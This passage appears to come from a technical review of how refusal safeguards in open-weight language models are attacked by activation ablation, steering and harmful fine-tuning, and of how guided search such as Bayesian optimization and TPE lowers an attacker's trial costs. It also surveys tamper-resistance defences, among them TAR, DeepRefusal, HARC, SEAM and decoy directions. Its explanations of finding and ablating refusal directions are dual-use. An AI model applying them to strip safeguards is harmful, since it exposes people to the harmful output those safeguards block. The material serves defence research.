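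Space-filling designs help more with broad peaks than with narrow ones. If each of three parameters must fall in the right fifth of its range, a Latin hypercube of 50 trials will include ten with the right value of any one parameter, but on average only 0.4 with all three right, the same as in random search.

Interactions can also be larger than main effects. Rocke gives results from an experiment by SKF, a Swedish maker of bearings. A standard bearing lasted 17 hours in the test. A new heat treatment alone raised this to 26 hours, and a change to the shape of the outer ring alone raised it to 25. Both changes together raised it to 85 hours, compared with the 34 hours expected if the effects had added up.

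A searcher who kept each improvement before trying the next would have found the 85-hour bearing. However, the experiment also tested a new cage, the part that holds the balls in place. With the new cage fitted, heat treatment alone cut the bearing's life from 19 hours to 16, so the same searcher would have rejected it. Changing the ring would then have given 21 hours. The best design combined all three changes and lasted 128 hours, but the searcher would have found it only by retrying heat treatment.

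The worst case is an intervention that works only when several settings pass a threshold together. Suppose the cooking intervention works 80% of the time when all four factors are high, and never otherwise. The half-fraction above includes that combination as trial 8. That trial's result would raise all seven estimates to 20 points, so every factor and every interaction would seem to matter equally. If the tester had run the other half of the design, all eight trials would have scored zero. The calculated effects would be misleading in either case, although the raw results from the first half would clearly show the one combination that works.

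### Interactions inside language models

Much of the evidence on how often such interactions occur in language models comes from activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one prompt with those from another to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) say in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers exploring a model typically patch one component at a time.

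The guide also explains how testing one component at a time can mislead. If a behaviour needs two components and both are disrupted, restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, disrupting only one has no effect. Real models have components of the second kind, called backup heads, which become active when others fail. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of what the model had lost. A safeguard with this redundancy could survive a test that ablates each part separately and still fail when someone ablates two parts together.

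In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much patching one site at a time can miss. They consider an idealized case in which the sites are linearly connected and the output is an unknown cubic polynomial in their activations. For *k* sites, the polynomial has (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)(*k* + 3)/6 coefficients, but single-site patching can determine only 1 + 3*k* independent combinations of them, however many trials the researcher runs.

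With two sites there are 10 coefficients and 7 combinations, which leaves 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and 16 combinations, and the undetermined share rises to 71.4%. These percentages describe the range of hypotheses that the data cannot separate, not the share of working interventions that a searcher would miss. Patching all the sites together, in every combination of four values per site, would determine every coefficient, but five sites would require 1,024 combinations.

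In trained models the problem was milder. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Single-site patching could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses they considered, but often only weakly. In 171 runs, patching two sites together made the interaction predicted from their connection more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, as single-site patching did.

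They then measured an interaction directly, in a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They changed two attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, separately and together. Their calculation was the one Yates used for peas, without the halving:

interaction = *Y*(both) − *Y*(first only) − *Y*(second only) + *Y*(neither)

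The median interaction was 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, but some were much larger, and the largest in a run was typically 17.4%. A repeat on 24 new prompts met the size limits the researchers had set in advance, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, and they call the result exploratory.

The experiment also fixed the later head's output, so it did not measure whether the earlier head changes that output. The result gives some support for adding up single-site effects in that circuit, but it is weak evidence about refusal in a modern chat model, where someone may change several layers at once and by larger amounts.

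### What an attacker would save

The half-fraction saves eight of 16 trials. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, with 200 answers per trial, this saves 48 cents for a small model and $9.60 for a much larger one. The working time needed to plan the design and interpret the aliases could easily be worth more than that. If each trial were a fine-tuning run costing $50, the same design would save $400, and a searcher with ten or more factors could save far more by screening.

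These reductions are inferred from general statistics, and an attack on a safeguard might not achieve them. The studies of steering, ablation and fine-tuning described earlier document sweeps and other kinds of search rather than designed experiments.

Unlike an experimenter trying to understand a process, an attacker doesn't need to estimate the effect of every factor and can stop at the first setting that works. If working settings are common, a few random trials will probably find one, so a designed experiment would save few trials. If only a narrow combination works, random search is slow, but a two-level screen may miss that combination. Screening should help an attacker most when trials are expensive, there are many factors and the response changes smoothly.

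Developers who test defences have more to gain, because they need to know which changes weaken a safeguard and whether any do so only in combination. Testing each pair of eleven possible changes separately would take 55 trials, whereas a 12-trial Plackett–Burman design includes every pair together three times. Those trials also include other changes, so a tester who sees the safeguard fail still has to find out which of them caused it.

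## How Bayesian optimization chooses the next trial

Unlike a factorial design, which fixes all its trials before the first result comes in, Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial or the next few. People do this informally when they tune something by hand. If a steering strength of 1 scored 40 and a strength of 2 scored 65, most people would try 2.5 before 0.5. Bayesian optimization makes this judgement with a calculation that can handle several settings at once and allow for noise.

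Machine-learning researchers adopted Bayesian optimization to choose settings for training runs, such as the size of a network and how fast its weights change. One trial can take hours, so it is worth spending some computation on choosing the next one well.

### The loop

Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, set out the general procedure:

1. Run a few starting trials, chosen at random or spread across the range.
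2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical estimate of how the score depends on the settings.
3. Use the surrogate to rate many untested settings by how useful a trial of each would be.
4. Run the setting with the highest rating as a real trial.
5. Add the result to the record and return to step 2, until the search budget runs out.

Only the trials require running the language model, because the next setting is calculated from a short table of past results. After 200 trials, this calculation took about 10 seconds with one of Bergstra and colleagues' two surrogates and 150 seconds with the other, while a trial could take up to an hour.

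### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

A surrogate must provide a predicted score for each untested setting and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The classic choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at different settings as correlated normal variables. The correlation is stronger between closer settings, so the result of a trial is most useful for predicting scores at nearby settings.

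The user has to choose how fast the correlation falls with distance. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, recommend a formula called the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

correlation = (1 + √5 *r* + 5*r*²/3) × e^(−√5 *r*)

Here *r* is the distance between two settings divided by a length scale, which is how far a setting must move before the score changes much. The correlation is 0.95 at a quarter of a length scale and 0.20 at 1.75 length scales.

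Suppose a tester is steering a model towards talking about cooking and scores each setting from 0 to 100. Before any trials, the surrogate predicts 50 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 15. The tester then tries a strength of 2 and measures 65, with measurement noise of 5 points. For a strength whose correlation with that trial is *ρ*, the updated prediction is

mean = 50 + *ρ* × 225/(225 + 25) × (65 − 50)

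variance = 225 × (1 − 0.9*ρ*²)

With a length scale of 1, this gives:

| Steering strength | Correlation with the trial | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 63.5 | 4.7 |
| 2.25 | 0.95 | 62.8 | 6.5 |
| 3.75 | 0.20 | 52.7 | 14.7 |

The prediction at a strength of 2 is 63.5, slightly below the measured 65, because a score that far above expectations is probably partly luck. The same principle applies with more trials, but the calculation uses matrices.

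Each setting has its own length scale. If the length scale is very long, the setting hardly affects the score, so the search can mostly ignore it. A handful of trials is too few to estimate the length scales precisely, so Snoek and colleagues average over many plausible values instead of using the single best estimate. In several of their tests, averaging found good settings in fewer trials.

### Expected improvement

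The tester now needs a rule for choosing between a safe candidate and an uncertain one. The most common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting every failure to beat it as zero. For a candidate with predicted mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is

EI = *σ* × [*z*Φ(*z*) + *φ*(*z*)], where *z* = (*μ* − best)/*σ*

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. (Snoek and colleagues write the formula for minimizing an error, which reverses the sign of the difference.)

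Suppose the best score so far is 65. One candidate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 2. In both cases *z* is −0.5, so each has a 31% chance of beating 65. The bracket is also the same for both:

−0.5 × 0.3085 + 0.3521 = 0.1978

Multiplying by the standard deviations gives an expected improvement of 1.98 for the candidate with a mean of 60 and 0.40 for the one with a mean of 64. The rule therefore picks the candidate with the lower predicted score, because if that candidate does beat the best score so far, it could do so by a large margin.

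In the cooking example, strengths of 2.25 and 3.75 have expected improvements of 1.65 and 1.66. By this formula, they are about equally worth trying, even though one is close to a good result and the other is in a range where almost nothing is known.

Snoek and colleagues also adapted the rule to trials of unequal length. A second Gaussian process predicts how long each trial will take, and the search maximizes expected improvement per second. On a genetics problem with 1,400 possible combinations, this version used more trials but found good settings sooner, because it began with quick, rough trials. This would also suit fine-tuning, where some runs take many times longer than others.

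Their best-known result came from tuning nine settings of an image classifier. An expert had carefully tuned it to an error rate of 18%, which matched the best published result. Bayesian optimization reached 14.98%.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A Gaussian process starts from a setting and predicts its score. Bergstra and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts from the scores and asks which settings tend to produce good ones. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits past trials into a good group, such as the top 15%, and a group with all the others. It then estimates how common each setting *x* is in the good group, *ℓ*(*x*), and in the rest, *g*(*x*). The next trial is the candidate with the highest ratio

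*ℓ*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

Bergstra and colleagues showed that, under this model, the candidate with the highest ratio also has the highest expected improvement.

Suppose a tester has run 20 trials, five in each quarter of a network's layers, and three of them count as good. TPE adds one to every count so that a few early failures do not rule out any quarter.

| Quarter of the network | Good trials | Other trials | *ℓ* | *g* | Ratio |
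|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | 1/7 | 6/21 | 0.50 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 2/7 | 5/21 | 1.20 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3/7 | 4/21 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 1/7 | 6/21 | 0.50 |

The third quarter looks best, but only two good trials support it. For numerical settings such as strength, TPE places a small bell curve around each past value and adds the curves together.

"Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another choice makes them relevant, such as the strength of a second steering direction. TPE easily handles these and mixtures of numerical and categorical settings. But its basic form models each setting separately, so it can be slow to find settings that work only in combination, like those in the SKF bearing experiment.

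Bergstra and colleagues compared the methods on two image-recognition tasks with 32 settings to tune. The automated searches had up to 200 trials each. Experts tuning by hand had used 82 trials on one task and 27 on the other.

| Search method | Error, recognizing convex shapes | Error, reading rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.1% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian process | 16.7% | 47.1% |
| Experts, by hand | 18.6% | 47.4% |
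| Random search | 19.0% | 50.5% |

Snoek and colleagues found the opposite order on two smaller problems, with two and four settings, so neither method is best on every problem. Their Gaussian process found the best result in fewer than half as many trials as TPE. The studies may disagree because their problems had different numbers of settings, or because Snoek and colleagues averaged over length scales and Bergstra and colleagues did not.

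### When each trial has two results

Expected improvement requires a single score, but each trial of an intervention produces two, one for the target behaviour and one for capability loss. The simplest solution is to combine them in a weighted average. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, gives equal weight to the gain in the chosen values and the logical quality of the answers. It tunes the settings on 132 scenarios and keeps another 132 for evaluation, so that luck in the search does not inflate the reported result.

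A setting can raise the average score even if it makes the model much less coherent. An unaltered model that never mentions cooking but always writes coherently would average 50. A setting that scores 100 for cooking and 30 for coherence would average 65, the same as one that scores 65 for both.

A constraint avoids this by setting a minimum for one result and maximizing the other. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept a steering setting only if more than 28 of its 32 test answers were reasonably fluent, because strong steering often produced nonsense that a judge could mistake for the target behaviour, such as hallucination.

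In Bayesian optimization, a common way to include a constraint is to fit a second surrogate to the capability loss *L* and multiply:

rating = EI × P(*L* ≤ *b*)

The second term is the predicted probability that the loss stays within the limit *b*. Suppose the candidate with an expected improvement of 1.98 has a 15% chance of staying within the limit, and the candidate with 0.40 has a 90% chance. Their ratings are 0.30 and 0.36, so the second candidate ranks higher. The formula assumes that the improvement and the loss are independent, which is doubtful for steering because stronger steering tends to increase both.

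A searcher who does not want to choose weights or limits in advance can keep every setting that no other setting beats on both results, and choose among them at the end. This takes more trials because the search has to map a range of trade-offs instead of finding one point.

### Searching for 20 concepts in three models

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied TPE to steering, using 20 concepts and three models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Most of the concepts were harmless, such as cooking, the sea, hedging and the Golden Gate Bridge, but a few, such as "evil", described undesirable behaviour.

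Each search had 50 trials to choose a layer and one of nine strengths. The 27-billion-parameter model has more than 500 such combinations. In each trial, the steered model answered 100 questions, and a judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The trial's score was the average of the two ratings.

Robertson and colleagues also ran a grid search on Gemma 3, testing three strengths at every fifth layer, for a total of 39 settings per concept. On average, TPE beat the grid's best result after about 15 trials. Some of that advantage probably came from having more layers and strengths to choose from, because the best setting may not have been on the grid. A random search over the same 500 combinations available to TPE would have been a harder test.

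Robertson and colleagues then tried to shorten the search by ruling out layers beforehand. To build a steering direction, they had already recorded 500 differences in activations at every layer, each between a prompt that called for the concept and one that called for its opposite. They measured how closely the differences at each layer agreed in direction at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and let TPE use only the 15 layers with the most agreement. The measurement needs no steered answers, so it adds almost no computation to the preparation.

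The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score fell by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed. The reduction was slightly larger, at 43%, in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has the most layers to rule out.

TPE's contribution to this is less clear. The optimization software that Robertson and colleagues used picks its first ten trials at random unless the user changes that setting. If they kept the default, many of the restricted searches came within 5% of their best score before TPE began choosing trials. Random search would also average 8.2 trials if about 12% of the remaining settings were good enough. Most of the saving may therefore have come from searching a smaller, better set of settings.

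The 95% target is also easier than it sounds, because an unaltered model gets close to 50 points for coherence alone. If the best setting scores 90 and the unaltered model 47.5, then 95% of the best score is 85.5, and reaching it requires only 89% of the possible gain.

The restriction noticeably hurt performance in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points at worst. One of the clearest failures was the Golden Gate Bridge in the small Gemma model. The best layers for it were near the end of the network, but agreement at the end of the prompt was highest in early layers, so the search never tried the best ones. Robertson and colleagues partly fixed this problem. When agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the answer peaked in different places, they searched the top layers for each. This cut the failures from 8 to 4.

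### Why some concepts stay expensive

Even with a well-chosen set of layers, concepts differed widely in how hard it was to find good settings. For some, many neighbouring layers and strengths worked about equally well, so almost any search would have found a good combination. For others, the good settings fell in such a narrow range that a small change in layer or strength ruined the result.

Robertson and colleagues trace part of this to how steadily a concept's direction holds from one question to the next. Steering uses a single direction, which is an average over many questions. If the direction for humour in answers about tax differs from the one in answers about gardening, the average is a compromise that fits neither very well. They measure the problem with a ratio they call granularity:

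granularity = agreement among differences from the same question / agreement among all differences

A granularity near 1 means that the direction is stable across questions, and a higher value means that it depends on the question. In the 27-billion-parameter model, granularity was low for professional tone and hedging but high for darkness and a fondness for numbers.

Concepts with higher granularity took more trials and had lower best scores, with moderate correlations of 0.44 and −0.46, respectively. Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the number of trials, so high granularity suggests a harder search but is a poor basis for predicting any one search.

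Adjusting the prompts used to build the direction did not solve the problem. On eight concepts, reweighting the prompts changed the score by 0.1 points on average, and dropping the least consistent ones lowered it by 0.7. For these concepts, using several directions, or one that changes with the question, would probably work better than running more trials of the same kind.

None of the 20 concepts was refusal, and the quality of refusal directions varies between models, so these averages do not show how many trials a search for a refusal direction would need.

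### Skipping most of the search

Hundia and colleagues took the use of geometry further and did without an optimizer. They worked with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters and five behaviours, including flattery, hallucination and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. Instead, they ranked the layers by how cleanly each one separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite:

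*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of the two sets of examples along the steering direction, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. Trying five strengths at only the three highest-ranked layers takes 15 runs.

The table shows the median share of the full sweep's gain that this recovered. Hundia and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers, and built the direction in three ways for the open-ended answers.

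| Test | Activations used to build the direction | Top layer only (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | At the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | Averaged over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | At the end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended | At the end of the answer | 33% | 90% |

These figures measure the gain over the unaltered model, so they are stricter than Robertson and colleagues' 95% target. But they are medians, and some individual results were much worse. With a direction built from the end of the prompt, the best layer raised Llama 3.1's hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.97, while the best of the three top-ranked layers reached only 0.60. The tests were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts. In the multiple-choice tests, the median gap between the three chosen layers and the best layer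 was two percentage points, or one question.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar saving with robots in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, where they steered models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They used geometry to choose the layer and narrow one of the other settings, then ran trials only on the remaining combinations. This gave 92% to 93% of the best success rate found by a full grid search, while testing 3% to 8% of the grid. They had also dropped the strongest steering level because earlier experiments showed it was harmful, so some of the saving relied on trials that these percentages don't count.

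In all three studies, measurements that needed no trials ruled out most of the poor settings. An optimizer can start from the reduced list, as it did in Robertson and colleagues' experiments, but it helps little when only 15 combinations are left.

### Where guided search stops helping

Most of these searches had two or three settings. A surrogate's predictions depend on similar settings giving similar results, and when there are many settings, almost all combinations are far from any that have been tried. If one trial is informative about a fifth of the range of each setting, it covers 4% of the possible combinations with two settings and about one ten-millionth with ten. *Steer2Adapt* (2026), which uses a Gaussian process to set the strengths of several steering directions together, needs 400 trials per search, including 50 spread across the range at the start.

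Often only a few settings matter, so the search problem is smaller than the number of settings suggests. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found this on most of the data sets they studied, although the important settings differed between data sets. This is also why random search usually beats a grid. A grid of nine trials over two settings tests only three values of each, while nine random trials test nine. If only one setting matters, six of the grid's nine trials repeat a value of it that was already tested.

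Random search can compete with more deliberate methods. Bergstra and Bengio tested it on seven data sets with 32 settings to choose, and found that it matched a careful combination of manual and grid search on four and beat it on one. Random search also needs no surrogate, and all its trials can run at the same time. Someone with 20 machines can finish 60 random trials in three rounds, whereas 20 guided trials run one after another take 20 rounds. Guided searches can also run several trials at once, but they then choose each one with less information.

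Noise affects the two surrogates differently. A Gaussian process includes a noise term, which pulls lucky scores back towards the average, as in the cooking example. TPE sorts trials by their raw scores, so a lucky trial can enter the good group and lead TPE to propose more trials near it. Neither surrogate corrects a judge's consistent mistakes, and both will fit them as if they were real successes.

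Bayesian optimization helps least when nearly every setting scores the same and only a few work. If 30 trials have all scored zero, the surrogate model has no trend to follow and can only spread the next trials out. The search is then roughly as slow as random search until a trial succeeds.

Bergstra and colleagues warn that a guided search can be slower than random sampling at finding the best setting if the pattern in the early results leads only to a local peak. Mixing in some random trials throughout the search reduces this risk with little extra effort.

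### What guidance is worth to an attacker

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) point out in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that public tools for removing safeguards already use a standard optimizer of this kind. People who test defences should therefore assume that even an attacker with no background in statistics will use a guided search.

Running fewer trials saves little money when each trial is cheap. In Robertson and colleagues' experiments, a trial took about four and a half minutes on one H100 chip for the 27-billion-parameter model and five and a half minutes on two H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model. Running 5.5 fewer trials, the average reduction across the three models, saves roughly half an hour, or about $1 to $3 at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour.

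If each fine-tuning run cost the hypothetical $50 used earlier, avoiding the same 5.5 trials would save $275. This assumes that poor settings could be ruled out in advance just as cheaply. But the measurements described here help choose a layer for steering, and fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once.

Researchers who repeat a search many times save far more. Robertson and colleagues ran about 30,000 evaluations and estimate that the project took 4,000 chip-hours, or $12,000 at the same price. A developer who tests every new version of a model against a dozen kinds of tampering faces a similar cost, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

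## Defences that make refusal harder to remove

A guided search saves trials only if some settings work and the attacker's measurements help to find them. Some defences lower the attack success rate *A* for as many settings as possible, which shrinks the share *q* that works. Others make the capability loss *L* rise along with *A*, so that removing refusals also makes the model less capable. A third kind leaves the working settings in place but corrupts the measurements an attacker would use to find them.

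Reducing *q* gives limited protection when trials are cheap. If a defence cut *q* from 5% to 0.1%, a random search would need 2,995 trials instead of 59 for a 95% chance of success. At the hypothetical 6 cents per trial for a small model, the cost would rise from $3.54 to about $180. A defence of this kind has to leave almost no working attacks, including ones its designers did not anticipate.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

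Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as trained refusal, and then repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
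3. Calculate which weight changes would make the copy safer, and apply them to the original.
4. In the same update, correct the original so that it still performs well on ordinary text.

Written as an objective, the training minimizes

*λ*₁ × E[*H*(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ × *R*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over many different attacks. *H* is high when the attacked model is harmful. *R* is high when the unattacked model does badly on ordinary text, or when its activations on that text drift from their starting values. The two *λ*s set the balance between safety and usefulness.

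Step 3 is a shortcut. An exact calculation would trace the effect of every original weight through the whole simulated training run. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the run as a fixed shift in the weights, so a change that helps the copy should also help the original.

The results depended heavily on the choice of *H*. Maximising the attacker's training error made that error jump in the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fall back, because the model had learned to obstruct only the start. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about every next word worked better and eventually blocked the whole run. For refusal, *H* is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to produce a refusal than a harmful answer.

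Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They added some of the attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and was far more resistant than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability. The test included only fine-tuning attacks and assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps.

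### Training against ablation

Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares a model for interference with its activations. For each training example, an inner search looks for the small change *δ* to the activations *x* that does the most harm, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

minimize over *θ* the maximum, over all |*δ*| ≤ *ε*, of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)

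The limit *ε* is the largest change the inner search may make. In principle, the search covers every kind of interference up to that size, but removing a whole direction can require a larger change.

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) simulates ablation during training. Every few steps, it re-estimates the refusal direction, removes it from most layers for some of the training examples, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

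Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, take a similar approach with DeepRefusal, but calculate the direction once, before training. They then choose at random, for each layer and each token, whether to ablate the direction there. The training examples also include answers that begin harmfully, which the model must learn to break off. This training reduced ablation's success rate on harmful requests from 92.5% to 0.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% for the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

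They also varied the probability of ablation during training, and measured how often the resulting Llama 3 models refused harmless questions that sound harmful:

| Probability of ablation in training | Success of ablation attack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

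Almost all of the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5. Higher values add little protection and make the model much more annoying to use.

Hardening a model against the loss of one direction may simply move refusal to another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore repeat the process. In each of ten rounds they find the direction that currently controls refusal, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without any of them. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the ablation formula becomes

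*x*′ = *x* − *QQ*ᵀ*x*

and the training minimizes

−log P(refusal | harmful prompt, using *x*′) + *λ* × KL(original model, new model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original's.

On Llama 3, ablating all ten directions together raised the success rate from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, where each round of training had ablated only the newest direction, the rate rose to 97%. This is good evidence that the method creates redundancy among the directions it finds.

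But an attacker would look for new directions. When Coalson and Hong measured new directions in four of the finished models and ablated them one at a time, the attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% against four other defences. The most effective attack used a direction found by optimization, which still worked on 17% of requests to Llama 3. Six attacks that change only the prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models.

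Results for the same defence vary widely between research groups. For ablation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended with LAT, Xie and colleagues report a success rate of 91%, Coalson and Hong report 52% or 24% depending on how they found the direction, and Muhamed and colleagues report 6.8%. For DeepRefusal on Llama 3, Coalson and Hong measured 16% and 38%, while its inventors had measured 0.2%. On Llama 2, Coalson and Hong measured at most 3%, while the inventors had measured 36.9%. The groups used different requests and ways of ablating, and perhaps different trained copies. A difference of a few points between defences tested in separate papers is therefore not evidence that one is stronger.

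### Changing how a model handles harmful requests

Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer itself. In training, one loss term pushes the model's activations on harmful prompts towards an unrelated or random pattern, while a second keeps its activations on harmless prompts from changing. If refusal fails, the answer should come out as gibberish, and in practice it often does. An attacker may get a model that no longer refuses but still gives no useful answers on harmful subjects. RepBend builds on this idea and adds further penalties that reshape the activations for harmful prompts.

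Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on the finding that models have separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. They found that successful jailbreaks suppress one or both before the model begins its answer. The model often recognizes the harm again while it is writing, by which time it has committed itself to answering. HARC (harmfulness and refusal coupling) trains the two directions to become active together. For a harmful prompt, its main loss is

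max(0, *m* − *p*₁) + max(0, *m* − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure how closely the activations align with the harm and refusal directions. The loss reaches zero only when both are at least *m*. The training applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer and penalizes either signal on harmless prompts.

HARC, a defence developed by Chua and colleagues, cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless prompts than before. But HARC was designed for attackers who can only write prompts, and Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples breaks it. They think this is because HARC changes only a small part of the activation space, which preserves the model's abilities but also makes the change easier to undo. If that is right, developers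 may have to accept some side effects for a lasting safeguard.

### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM (Wang et al., 2025) allows harmful fine-tuning but makes it ruin the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes how SEAM works.

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, so fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*₂ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. SEAM minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

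cos(*g*₁, *g*₂) = *g*₁ · *g*₂ / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|)

The reason this hurts an attacker follows from a short calculation. A small fine-tuning step of size *η* changes the weights by −*ηg*₁, which changes the loss on ordinary text by about

−*η* × |*g*₁| × |*g*₂| × cos(*g*₁, *g*₂)

Suppose both gradients have length 2 and *η* is 0.01. One step of the attacker's training lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.04. If the cosine is 0.5, the loss on ordinary text also falls by 0.02, so the step slightly improves the model in general. If SEAM has brought the cosine to −0.5, the loss on ordinary text rises by 0.02, and the damage builds up with each step.

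Of the objective's other two terms, one raises the model's loss on harmful answers from the start, and the other trains it to refuse. Unlike TAR, SEAM has no separate term for performance on ordinary text, because training on refusals turned out to preserve the model's usefulness better.

The calculation holds only for small steps near the released weights, and the angle between the gradients can change as the weights move. Legitimate users might also trigger the damage if their data resembled the harmful examples, as toxicology course material might. Ablation follows no gradient, so it does not trigger the damage, and Kuo and colleagues found that it usually bypassed SEAM and sometimes TAR.

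### Planting a false refusal direction

To ablate refusal, an attacker first has to find it, usually by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues introduced in September 2026, corrupts that measurement by editing the model so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal unrelated to refusal. The measured difference then points mostly towards this decoy signal, so removing that direction leaves refusal working.

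The basic version rewrites one neuron in each of several layers, choosing neurons that had little effect on the model. The new neuron reads *a*, the extent of the activations along the refusal direction, and writes along a decoy direction *u* at right angles to it:

decoy signal = *s* × *βa*² × *σ*(*βa*) × *u*

The numbers *s* and *β* control the size and sharpness of the response, and *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When *a* is strongly negative, the decoy almost vanishes. When *a* is large and positive, doubling it roughly quadruples the decoy, so the neuron responds mainly to harmful prompts.

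The curved response is important because an attacker can get around linear edits by measuring the edited model and finding the refusal direction in its new place. When Muhamed and colleagues tried to disguise refusal with linear edits, such as rotating its direction, ablation still succeeded 68% to 92% of the time.

Training then chooses the decoy directions while the rest of the model stays fixed. It minimizes the sum

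refuse + retain + *λ* × confuse + first word

- The "refuse" term is low when the model declines harmful requests.
- The "retain" term is low when its predictions on harmless prompts match the original's.
- The "confuse" term simulates an attack on the edited model, by measuring a direction and ablating it, and is low when this changes nothing.
- The "first word" term is low when refusals begin as refusals. Without it, the model learned to begin by agreeing and then refuse in mid-sentence.

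On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method cut the success rate of a standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. The rate was 43.2% without the "confuse" term and 41.8% without the "first word" term. With untrained random decoys it was still 72.3%, so a signal at right angles to refusal must also dominate the attacker's measurement to be an effective defence.

DDO needs 256 prompts and about two minutes on one A100, an older data-centre chip. The trained defences in the same study took 1 to 15 hours, hence the claim that DDO is 30 to 450 times faster. That ratio assumes each method is run with only one setting. Muhamed and colleagues used the tree-structured Parzen estimator to try 30 DDO settings per model, which takes about an hour. In their tests on several model families, they tried three to five settings for each rival. When all these runs are counted, DDO is more like 3 to 75 times faster.

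### How much refusal a misled attacker can remove

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal a misled attacker can hit. They define the overlap between the directions an attacker ablates and the directions that really control refusal, which runs from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (at least one direction in common). The overlap can be no larger than the refusal signal in the attacker's measurements divided by the margin by which the decoys outweigh everything else:

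overlap ≤ *ρ*ᵣ / (*σₖ* − *ρ*)

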